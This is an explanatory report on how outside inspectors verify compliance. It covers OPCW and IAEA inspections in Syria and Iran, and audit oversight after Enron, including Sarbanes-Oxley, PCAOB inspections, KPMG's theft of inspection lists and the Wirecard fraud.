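Chlorine is difficult for inspectors because it is not on any schedule. A country may keep it for purifying water without declaring it as a weapon, but it becomes a chemical weapon once the country intends to poison someone with it. An accurate list of Syria's scheduled chemicals would therefore not have ruled out chlorine attacks. The use of sarin after 2014, by contrast, meant that someone had kept or made a supply that inspectors had not accounted for, although attributing each attack took a separate investigation.

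In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the problems with its declaration. Syria did neither. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time a member had lost them in this way. Losing its vote was a small penalty for a government fighting a civil war with Russian support, and the OPCW still could not force its way into a suspected depot.

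Russia disputes the investigators' conclusions. In September 2026 its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused the OPCW of politicising its work and prolonging it for over a decade, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). He demanded clear and verifiable evidence, though inspectors had by then found some of the hidden munitions.

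### What inspectors found after Assad's fall

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities invited the OPCW to return, and its teams started visiting suspected sites in March 2025. They had information on more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Assad had declared. In August they sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratory analysis identified a chemical warfare agent. Further samples in January 2026 contained a second agent.

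Inspectors can lose evidence even when the host wants to help. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and Syria postponed a visit because the area was unsafe, and the OPCW advised the Syrians to guard the cylinders where they were. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors saw parts at the scrapyard that might have come from the cylinders. The OPCW informed its member states, and Syria opened an investigation.

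In May 2026, a team found dozens of chemical munitions at undeclared sites in central and coastal Syria, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. According to Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Abdulghany (2026), writing for a Syrian human rights group in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, counts more than 70 rockets and bombs. He also lists hexamine, a stabiliser that investigators had linked to the government's sarin. He calls Assad's declaration deliberate fraud, while the OPCW has said more cautiously that the former government withheld information.

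Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports that Syria amended the old declaration in June to add a production facility, a chemical for making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. The OPCW's council restored Syria's voting rights in July. The OPCW had reported in late May that Syria had still not completed any of the measures set in 2020, but the members had since allowed the council to take progress into account. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction they had confirmed in Syria since 2014.

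In the latest update, on 24 November, the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told its members that there had been "important progress" in recent months (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). According to the newspaper's Arabic edition, a team had identified equipment early that month that was probably connected with making or using chemical weapons. A Syrian minister told the same meeting that his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

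Much remains unchecked, as inspectors had visited just over 20 locations by May. The war between Iran and the American-Israeli alliance had forced them to leave Syria for some weeks, and Syria's envoy says that Israeli air strikes have also stopped work at times. After Assad fell, Israel bombed chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from extremists. The strikes may have achieved that, but inspectors cannot accurately count weapons that have been bombed.

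The OPCW was also short a quarter of its annual budget in November, mainly because the United States had not paid its full share, and Dallafior planned to pause deployments to Syria in December, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he does not think a completely accurate declaration will be possible. He has a reason to lower expectations, but Iraq's example suggests that he is probably right.

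### The Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol extends what a state has to declare beyond nuclear material and the plants that handle it to include uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. This gives analysts more ways to catch inconsistencies, such as a factory that makes thousands of centrifuge parts when the declared plants need only a few hundred.

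Under the protocol, inspectors can request complementary access, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. Managed access applies to these visits too. The IAEA can use them to look for undeclared material at a declared site or to resolve a question elsewhere, but not to routinely check everything in a declaration.

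Inspectors can wipe surfaces at the places they visit with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories. The method works because nuclear plants shed microscopic particles. A particle of uranium dioxide one micrometre across contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium about 0.7% of these are uranium-235, so a much higher share means that someone has enriched the uranium. Washing a room removes most of the dust, but inspectors need only a few particles. They can't easily tell who enriched the uranium, or where.

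### Iran and the traces at Kalaye Electric

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants, including one at Natanz. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and found a large centrifuge plant under construction. The rules that applied to Iran at the time required it to provide design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so hiding the construction was not necessarily a breach. Iran then agreed to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them.

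The agency also wanted to examine Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran said that it had made centrifuge parts there but had never tested centrifuges with uranium at the site. It refused to let inspectors take samples until August, when they noticed that the workshop had been extensively renovated. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye between 1998 and 2002.

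Iran blamed the highly enriched particles on second-hand parts from abroad. Inspectors obtained comparable parts from Pakistan, and in 2005 they concluded that the evidence mostly supported Iran's explanation. The samples had exposed a false statement about Kalaye, but they did not prove that Iran had made highly enriched uranium.

This success owed more to environmental sampling than to the Additional Protocol, which Iran did not sign until December 2003. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily for about two years and stopped in February 2006, after the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council.

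In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant. Days later, the American, British and French leaders revealed that it lay inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. They argued that it was too small to fuel power reactors but large enough to make material for a bomb. Iran replied that it had gone back to the old 180-day rule in 2007. The IAEA rejected this argument because a state can't change that arrangement on its own. The Fordow case suggests how much inspectors lost when Iran stopped applying the protocol, though they might not have found the plant even with it. Western intelligence services had been watching the site for some time.

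### Continuous monitoring and its end

In a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer monitoring than ever before. Instruments at Natanz measured the enrichment of uranium as the gas flowed through the pipes. Electronic seals recorded any attempt to open them, and inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily. The IAEA used cameras to monitor workshops that made centrifuge rotors, so it could track centrifuges before Iran installed them. Iran also resumed applying the Additional Protocol.

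The agreement's critics objected most to its procedure for suspicious sites. If Iran and the inspectors disagreed about access, they and the other parties had up to 24 days to resolve the dispute. Uranium particles would probably survive a clean-up of that length, as they had at Kalaye. Computer work on a bomb design, or tests without nuclear material, would leave much less to find.

In January 2020 the IAEA asked Iran for access to two old sites under the protocol, which provides for access within 24 hours. Inspectors got in only after a political agreement that August. They found uranium particles at both sites, as they already had at a warehouse that Israel publicly identified in 2018. Iran never explained these traces to the agency's satisfaction. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate fully over undeclared material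 and activities at several sites.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits a year later. Inspectors continued to measure the growing stockpile. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol and the extra monitoring. The cameras went on recording for a while, but Iran kept the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The IAEA later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges and their main parts and could not restore it.

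That loss was serious because a hidden plant needs relatively few centrifuges. If a workshop could make 100 rotors a month, then after four years without monitoring, inspectors would have to allow for up to 4,800 uncounted rotors, even if the workshop had stood idle. Inspectors could still account for the uranium in the declared enrichment plants, which they visited almost every day.

### Iran after the June 2025 strikes

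Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff at the end of June for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. These dates come from the Iranian news site Tabnak's unofficial Persian text of an IAEA report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

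The agency and Iran agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that inspectors returned to several undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran, but not to the bombed ones. Iran did not provide the special report it owed the agency on what had happened to its uranium, and on 20 November it declared the Cairo agreement void. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities.

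At the time of the first strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. It contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. The figure was fairly reliable because inspectors had been at the plants until just before the attacks. In November 2026, the agency could not verify the uranium's location or condition, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

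| Item | IAEA's last reliable information | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge production | February 2021 | Agency can't reconstruct the record |
| 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium | June 2025 | Location and condition unverified |
| 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium | June 2025 | Location unknown |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | None; Iran declared it in June 2025 | Never inspected; exact location unknown |
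| Bushehr power plant | September 2026 | Most recent inspection was in September |

IAEA inspectors had planned to visit the new Isfahan plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency still does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

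In his report of 13 November, Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. He encouraged Iran to accept gradual steps towards normal inspections. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* also quotes him acknowledging that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation".

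Iran says it can't resume normal inspections while the United States threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities again. The argument has some force, because an accurate report on the uranium would also help an attacker choose targets, and military action has twice followed IAEA findings. Iran also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear work, which it thinks could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi has promised to protect confidential information but can't guarantee that Iran won't be attacked.

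The agency holds that Iran may not legally suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In its June 2026 report, it called verification of the uranium "long overdue", according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*. Iran may have a genuine security reason for keeping inspectors out, but that would not rule out the possibility that the uranium is missing.

### How long earlier findings last

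Once inspectors have confirmed that a weapon was destroyed, the finding remains true without further inspections. The OPCW's record of the Syrian chemicals that inspectors saw destroyed in 2014 would be accurate even if the agency never returned to Syria, whatever Assad hid elsewhere.

Findings about location go out of date much faster. The containers of Iran's highly enriched uranium are small enough to move by lorry. The IAEA aims to detect the removal of such material within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check for 17 months. The 440.9 kg figure still holds for June 2025, and inspectors would start from it if they returned. In June 2026 Grossi said there was a widespread impression that the uranium was still near Isfahan, but this impression was not based on an inspection.

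Even if inspectors returned, they might not be able to account for all of Iran's highly enriched uranium. If they accounted for 90% of it, the missing 44 kg would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, enough for a bomb by the IAEA's measure. Inspectors would not know whether it was under a collapsed tunnel or Iran had moved it, and they had the same problem with Iraq's missing weapons.

Withdrawing access does not prove cheating. North Korea shut out inspectors after they had caught it in a false declaration, and it later tested a bomb, whereas Iran shut them out after two countries had bombed its plants. Iran's decision might reasonably raise suspicion, but the inspectors have no new evidence of where the uranium went. Iran could remove much of the doubt by letting them measure what is in the containers, if they are intact.

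## Audits of company controls and the detection of fraud since Enron

### What Arthur Andersen could see at Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and had permanent offices in its Houston headquarters. For part of the 1990s, Andersen also ran Enron's internal audit, the department that checks a company's own procedures. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

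Much of Enron's false profit came from deals with partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. A committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, described the deals in its *Report of Investigation* (2002). The most damaging ones involved four entities called the Raptors. They agreed to cover any losses on Enron's stakes in other companies, so Enron did not report those losses. But the Raptors had little to pay with except Enron's own stock, and their protection became worthless when that stock fell along with the investments. The committee concluded that these deals had added almost $1 billion to Enron's reported profits in five quarters.

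Andersen knew how the Raptors worked. It had charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on Fastow's partnerships and a related one called Chewco. Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting specialists, objected to the treatment of the Raptors, and the firm took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. In February 2001 senior partners discussed dropping Enron as a client but kept it, noting that its fees could reach $100 million a year.

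Andersen did lack some facts about Chewco, one of Enron's partnerships. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave such a partnership out of its accounts if outsiders put up at least 3% of the capital. Chewco did not qualify, because Enron had secretly provided cash to secure part of the outsiders' money. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld the side agreement covering this cash. More access might have exposed Chewco, but it would have made little difference to the Raptors, because Andersen already had the information it needed, had helped with the accounting, and stood to lose a large income by objecting.

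In autumn 2001, staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shredded documents related to Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report and vouch for the controls behind it. Anyone who wilfully signs a false certificate risks up to 20 years in prison. Managers had long signed letters to their auditors, but the new certificates are public.

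Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to report every year on whether their controls over financial reporting work. The auditor of a larger company must also give its own opinion on those controls. Before the act, investors rarely learned what auditors had found about a company's controls.

The act also bans auditors from selling audit clients many other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal audit. They can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The committee, which is made up of independent directors, now hires the auditor and sets its fee, as managers used to do. It must also give employees a way to report accounting concerns anonymously. The company still pays for its own audit, so the act reduced but did not remove the kind of conflict of interest that existed at Enron.

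Congress created the PCAOB to write auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish violations. Until then, the large firms had mostly reviewed one another. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees, and the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget.

### Testing one control

An invented example shows how auditors test a control. A manufacturer has $60 million in the bank, and its auditor treats an error of $5 million or more as material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. To keep the ledger from showing money that does not exist, an accountant compares it with the bank statements every month and lists the differences. The financial controller must then investigate any difference above $50,000 and sign the list.

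The auditor first checks the control's design, which means asking whether it would catch a material error if everyone followed it. The auditor does this by going through one month's comparison alongside the people who do it. If the treasurer can make payments and also supplies the bank statements, the design is poor, because he could take money and alter the statements. If the accountant instead downloads the statements directly from the bank, the auditor must still check that the list of bank accounts is complete.

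The auditor then tests whether the control operated throughout the year. The auditor picks several months, obtains the statements, repeats the comparison, and looks for evidence that the controller resolved the large differences. The standards set no sample size, but firms commonly test two to five instances of a monthly control. If the controller was away from September to November and nobody did the review, an auditor who tests three months at random has a 62% chance of picking at least one of the missed months, and an auditor who tests five has an 84% chance. The controller was back in December, but one good month is not enough to support the auditor's year-end opinion.

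The auditor then grades the failure. A material weakness exists if there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or catch a material error in time. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of the people who oversee the accounts, and anything smaller is a deficiency. The grade depends on what could have gone wrong, so the failure here matters even though no money is missing. Nobody was reviewing accounts that held $60 million, and an error of $5 million could have gone unnoticed. The auditor would probably report a material weakness unless another control filled the gap, such as a separate check by head office of every large balance.

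An auditor who finds even one material weakness must declare the company's controls ineffective, but can still approve the accounts after checking the balances directly with the banks. Controls can also appear to work while employees are stealing, because an accountant and a controller who are in on the theft together can produce a perfect reconciliation for every month of the year.

### Studies of section 404

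If control reports work as a warning, companies that later correct their accounts should have reported weak controls beforehand. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined companies whose corrections could be traced to weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time. The sample leaves out companies that fixed their controls before an error occurred, so it can't show how often the reports prevented errors. The findings suggest that a clean report is poor evidence that a company's controls have no serious weakness.

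Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the exemption for small companies to estimate the requirement's effects, comparing companies just above the size threshold with similar ones just below it. Those above it paid much higher audit fees and reported profits more cautiously, and the requirement lowered the market value of small companies.

In 2010 Congress made the exemption from the auditor's opinion permanent for companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in earnings because they left weak controls unrepaired. They also estimated that the companies' shares were overvalued by $935 million because investors did not know about the weaknesses. The overvaluation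 mostly reflects a delay in bad news, so it shouldn't simply be added to the lost earnings. Even so, the study suggests that the auditor's opinion is worth its cost for many small companies, although this result depends on a model of which companies had unreported weaknesses.

### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and most others at least once every three years. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, its inspectors choose which audits to examine, and the firm cannot influence the choice. They read the auditors' working papers for selected parts of each audit and interview the people who did the work. If they suspect a problem, they discuss it with the firm and describe it in writing, and the firm can reply before the PCAOB decides whether to report it.

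The main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. Such a failure does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The inspectors see what the auditor kept and what the company published, but they have no direct access to the company's managers or books. For example, they can establish that an auditor didn't check a warehouse properly, but they often can't tell whether the stock was there.

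Inspectors also assess the firm's quality control, meaning its procedures for training, supervising and reviewing its staff. By law, the PCAOB must keep criticisms of these procedures secret if the firm satisfies it within 12 months that it has dealt with them. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but their clients' shareholders may never learn of them.

### How KPMG obtained the inspectors' list

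A surprise inspection works only if the firm doesn't know which files the inspectors will ask for. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, and he brought confidential inspection plans with him. Over the next two years, an employee still at the PCAOB leaked newer inspection lists through another former PCAOB employee at KPMG.

In 2016 KPMG partners used a list to review several bank audits again after the firm had signed its opinions. Auditors have 45 days after issuing a report to finish assembling their files, so late changes did not necessarily look suspicious. The extra work may have improved those files, but a good result for them was no evidence of the quality of audits that were not on the list.

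A KPMG partner, not the inspectors, exposed the scheme in early 2017. She reported the leak after learning that inspectors had selected one of her audits. KPMG informed the authorities and dismissed the people involved. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and cheating by its staff on training exams.

### Access to audit firms in China

Foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States also have to accept PCAOB inspections. For more than a decade, China refused to allow the inspections, citing sovereignty and state secrets. The PCAOB could in principle have punished the audit firms, but the firms could not hand over their papers without breaking Chinese law.

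In 2020 Congress shifted the pressure to companies with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. About 200 companies risked losing their American listings, and the Chinese government wanted them to keep access to American investors.

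The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022. It allowed the PCAOB to choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers, and interview staff. More than 30 PCAOB employees then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. In December the PCAOB announced that it had received full access, and Congress shortened the three-year limit to two years.

The results, published in May 2023, showed serious deficiencies in all four audits inspected at KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and in three of the four inspected at PwC in Hong Kong. Eight audits, chosen partly for their risk, are weak evidence about the average Chinese audit, and the PCAOB said it had seen similar results in other places it was inspecting for the first time. That November it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million in total because more than a thousand staff had shared answers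 to training tests.

The PCAOB has continued to inspect mainland firms. Its reports dated 24 July 2025 include one on Shandong Haoxin, a small firm it fined in 2023 (PCAOB, 2025).

Some evidence suggests that access improves audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with those in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection reported more control weaknesses and warned more often that a client might not survive. The countries also differed in other ways, but auditors may have become more careful because an inspector might read their files.

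The threat of delisting worked because it made inspectors' access a condition of market entry, and China valued the market. The PCAOB has to judge every year whether it still has full access, so the threat remains. The threat would be much weaker against a government willing to move its companies' listings home.

### The deficiency rates for 2025

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspections of the six largest American audit firms. The figures below come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

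| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell from 20% to 8% in a year. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit industry, says that only one of 312 inspected audits at the six firms led a company to restate its accounts.

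Smaller firms do worse. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) put the rate for all inspected firms at 39% in 2024, down from 46% the year before. The rate is higher still for audits of brokers, which the PCAOB reports separately. It was 66% in 2025, down from more than 75%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

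Inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky, so none of these figures estimates the share of all audits that are deficient. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) reports that in 2024 inspectors chose 48 EY audits for their risk and found 17 (35%) deficient. They chose the other 16 at random or to study a special topic, and found only one (6%) deficient. The combined rate of 28% therefore probably made EY's average audit look worse than it was.

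In 2025, inspectors found no deficiencies in the 12 EY audits they picked at random. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a firm with deficiencies in about 22% of its audits would still have a 5% chance of the same result. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms, because the mix of audits changes.

The most common faults at EY involved control tests like the one in the manufacturer's example. In 2024, 13 EY audits did not sufficiently test whether controls were well designed or worked in practice. In ten, the auditors had not properly checked the controls over the data that other controls relied on. By 2025, these numbers had fallen to two and one, respectively.

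### Better audits or softer inspections?

George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that audits improved so much in a year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's rate to between 14% and 17%, not 8%. He puts the odds that chance explains EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000, a figure he got from an AI model and then checked. This figure rules out chance only if inspectors chose similar audits in both years.

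Kramer suspects political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can ask the board to change a draft report, and can ask the SEC to review the final one before publication. The previous year's Big Four reports all had the same date, but the new ones were dated up to nine weeks apart, with EY's last. Kramer thinks the board may have removed findings that its staff had proposed. He notes that the PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for EY, and wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm. He admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

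The timing casts some doubt on his explanation. George Botic, then the acting chair, said in September 2025 that deficiency rates at the largest firms were falling again (Ho, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, 2025). A few days later EY predicted a rate below 10% (Bloomberg Law, *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results*, 2025). That would mean at most six deficient audits out of 64, compared with 18 the year before. The new chair did not take office until February 2026, so changes under him could explain only a small part of EY's fall to three.

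The Big Four's rate was as low as 12% in 2020, which makes 8% less extraordinary. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. But inspectors may still have become more lenient during 2025, when the PCAOB's survival was already in question. Audit committees could help settle this by asking their auditors for the draft findings, which the firms are free to share with them.

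### The PCAOB's plans in 2026

The PCAOB now wants to spend less effort on individual audits and more on firms' quality control. The SEC approved changes to the quality-control standard, QC 1000, on 2 November 2026, according to Vien in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. The standard requires firms to design quality-control procedures and report on them to the PCAOB every year. Later that month, the board adopted a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The 2026 budget was $362.1 million. The PCAOB also divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units, including one for international cases (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

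There is a good argument for looking at quality control, because a flaw in how a firm trains or supervises people can affect all of its audits. A firm may carry out thousands, and inspectors examine parts of 64. But good procedures don't show that the auditors of a particular company gathered enough evidence. The change could also leave the public knowing less, because the PCAOB publishes failings in individual audits but not most of its criticism of quality control.

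### Who finds fraud?

Inspections measure whether auditors follow the standards, not how much fraud auditors find. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) investigated who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that were dismissed or settled for very little, and traced each remaining case through news reports and legal documents.

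Among frauds that companies did not disclose themselves, employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees often know about a fraud before anyone else, but they have good reasons to keep quiet. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had been dismissed, pushed out or given different duties. Employees seem more likely to report fraud when they can be paid for doing so. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

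The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed and that led to a substantial lawsuit. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024) used Andersen's collapse to estimate how many stayed hidden. Its former clients all had to find new auditors, who had every reason to look hard at the old accounts, as did journalists and investors. If this scrutiny exposed all their frauds, and fraud had been equally common at other companies, then

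normal detection rate = share of other companies exposed ÷ share of Andersen's former clients exposed

The researchers found that only about one in three frauds comes to light. From this they estimated that about 10% of large listed American companies are committing fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%.

Both assumptions could be wrong. If Andersen's clients had been one and a half times as likely to commit fraud as other companies, the normal detection rate would be one in two, and the 10% estimate would fall to about 7%. The paper compared Andersen's clients with other companies before the collapse and found no sign that they were worse. But if the new auditors missed some frauds, the true figure would be higher than 10%.

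The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about occupational fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Investigators closed them between January 2024 and September 2025, according to the accounting firm PBMares (2026). Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees, as Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026) reports. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), tips also uncovered 43% of cases, more than three times the share of the next most common method, and external auditors uncovered only about 3%.

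That comparison is somewhat unfair to auditors. The median loss in the 2026 survey was $104,000, which is far too small to matter in the accounts of a large company, and many of the organisations may not have had an external audit. The sample includes only cases that an organisation paid someone to investigate and whose investigator answered the survey, so it leaves out frauds that nobody noticed or that an employer dealt with quietly.

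All these studies also leave out the frauds that audits prevent. A manager who expects the auditor to write to the bank may decide not to invent a deposit. If an auditor makes a client remove a false sale before the accounts are published, researchers have no false accounts to count. Auditors could therefore expose only a tenth of known frauds and still be one of the main reasons there are not more. The ACFE finds lower losses in organisations with anti-fraud controls, but those organisations may also be better run in other ways. The studies are more useful for judging whether investors can rely on auditors to expose a fraud that is already under way, and their evidence on this is discouraging.

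### Wirecard

The German payments company Wirecard entered the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies, in 2018. It claimed to earn much of its profit in countries where it had no licence and worked through partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. The partners supposedly paid Wirecard's share into accounts in Asia that a trustee held for it. By the end of 2019 these accounts were meant to contain €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets.

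EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had not asked the bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money. EY had relied on documents from the trustee and from Wirecard. Asking the trustee made some sense because it would be the bank's customer in such an arrangement, but Wirecard had chosen the trustee. The auditors of McKesson & Robbins had also accepted letters from custodians who were part of the fraud.

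The Financial Times had been publishing doubts about Wirecard since 2015. In January 2019, with help from a former in-house lawyer at the company, it reported allegations of forged contracts in Singapore. The German financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares, and filed a criminal complaint against the journalists. In October the newspaper published documents suggesting that much of the partner business was fake, and Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG for a special audit.

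KPMG had a narrower task than EY and did not have to give an opinion on the accounts. It looked for original evidence of the partner business from 2016 to 2018 but did not get it, because the trustee from those years did not cooperate and the partners did not provide the transaction data. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm whether the revenue existed or verify about €1 billion in the trustee accounts. Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulation, which was a very generous reading because the report's main finding was that the evidence was missing.

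EY was still auditing Wirecard's 2019 accounts. By then €1.9 billion had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines under a new trustee. EY asked for a test transfer of part of the money to Germany, but it never arrived. When EY contacted the banks' head offices, they replied that the account documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that EY could not find adequate evidence that the money existed, and a week later it filed for insolvency. Markus Braun, its chief executive, has denied wrongdoing and says that others deceived him.

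EY described the case as an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and argued that even a very thorough audit might not uncover such collusion. It added that its own checks had finally exposed the missing money. Both points are partly right. Forged confirmations can fool a careful auditor, and EY did refuse to sign in 2020. But asking the banks ended the fraud, and auditors had known how to do that for decades. EY could have tried it years earlier, and the newspaper reports gave it more reason to do so than most auditors have.

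In April 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

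## Examiners and assessors stationed inside companies

EY's auditors returned to Wirecard every year but did not stay between audits. Some American regulators keep inspectors at a company all year, and others require a company to admit outside assessors every two years for decades. Long contact should help inspectors find problems that arise between visits, or that only someone who knows the business well would understand. It can still fail if inspectors miss a problem, see it but don't report it, or report it and nothing changes.

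### How resident bank examiners work

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supervises the largest banking groups through its regional banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, its New York branch assigned a team of 12 to 40 people to each of the biggest firms in its district, according to a statement by the New York Fed (2014). Some examiners work in the offices of the firm they supervise. By law, the firm must give them any information or document they ask for, whereas American auditors have to negotiate for access.

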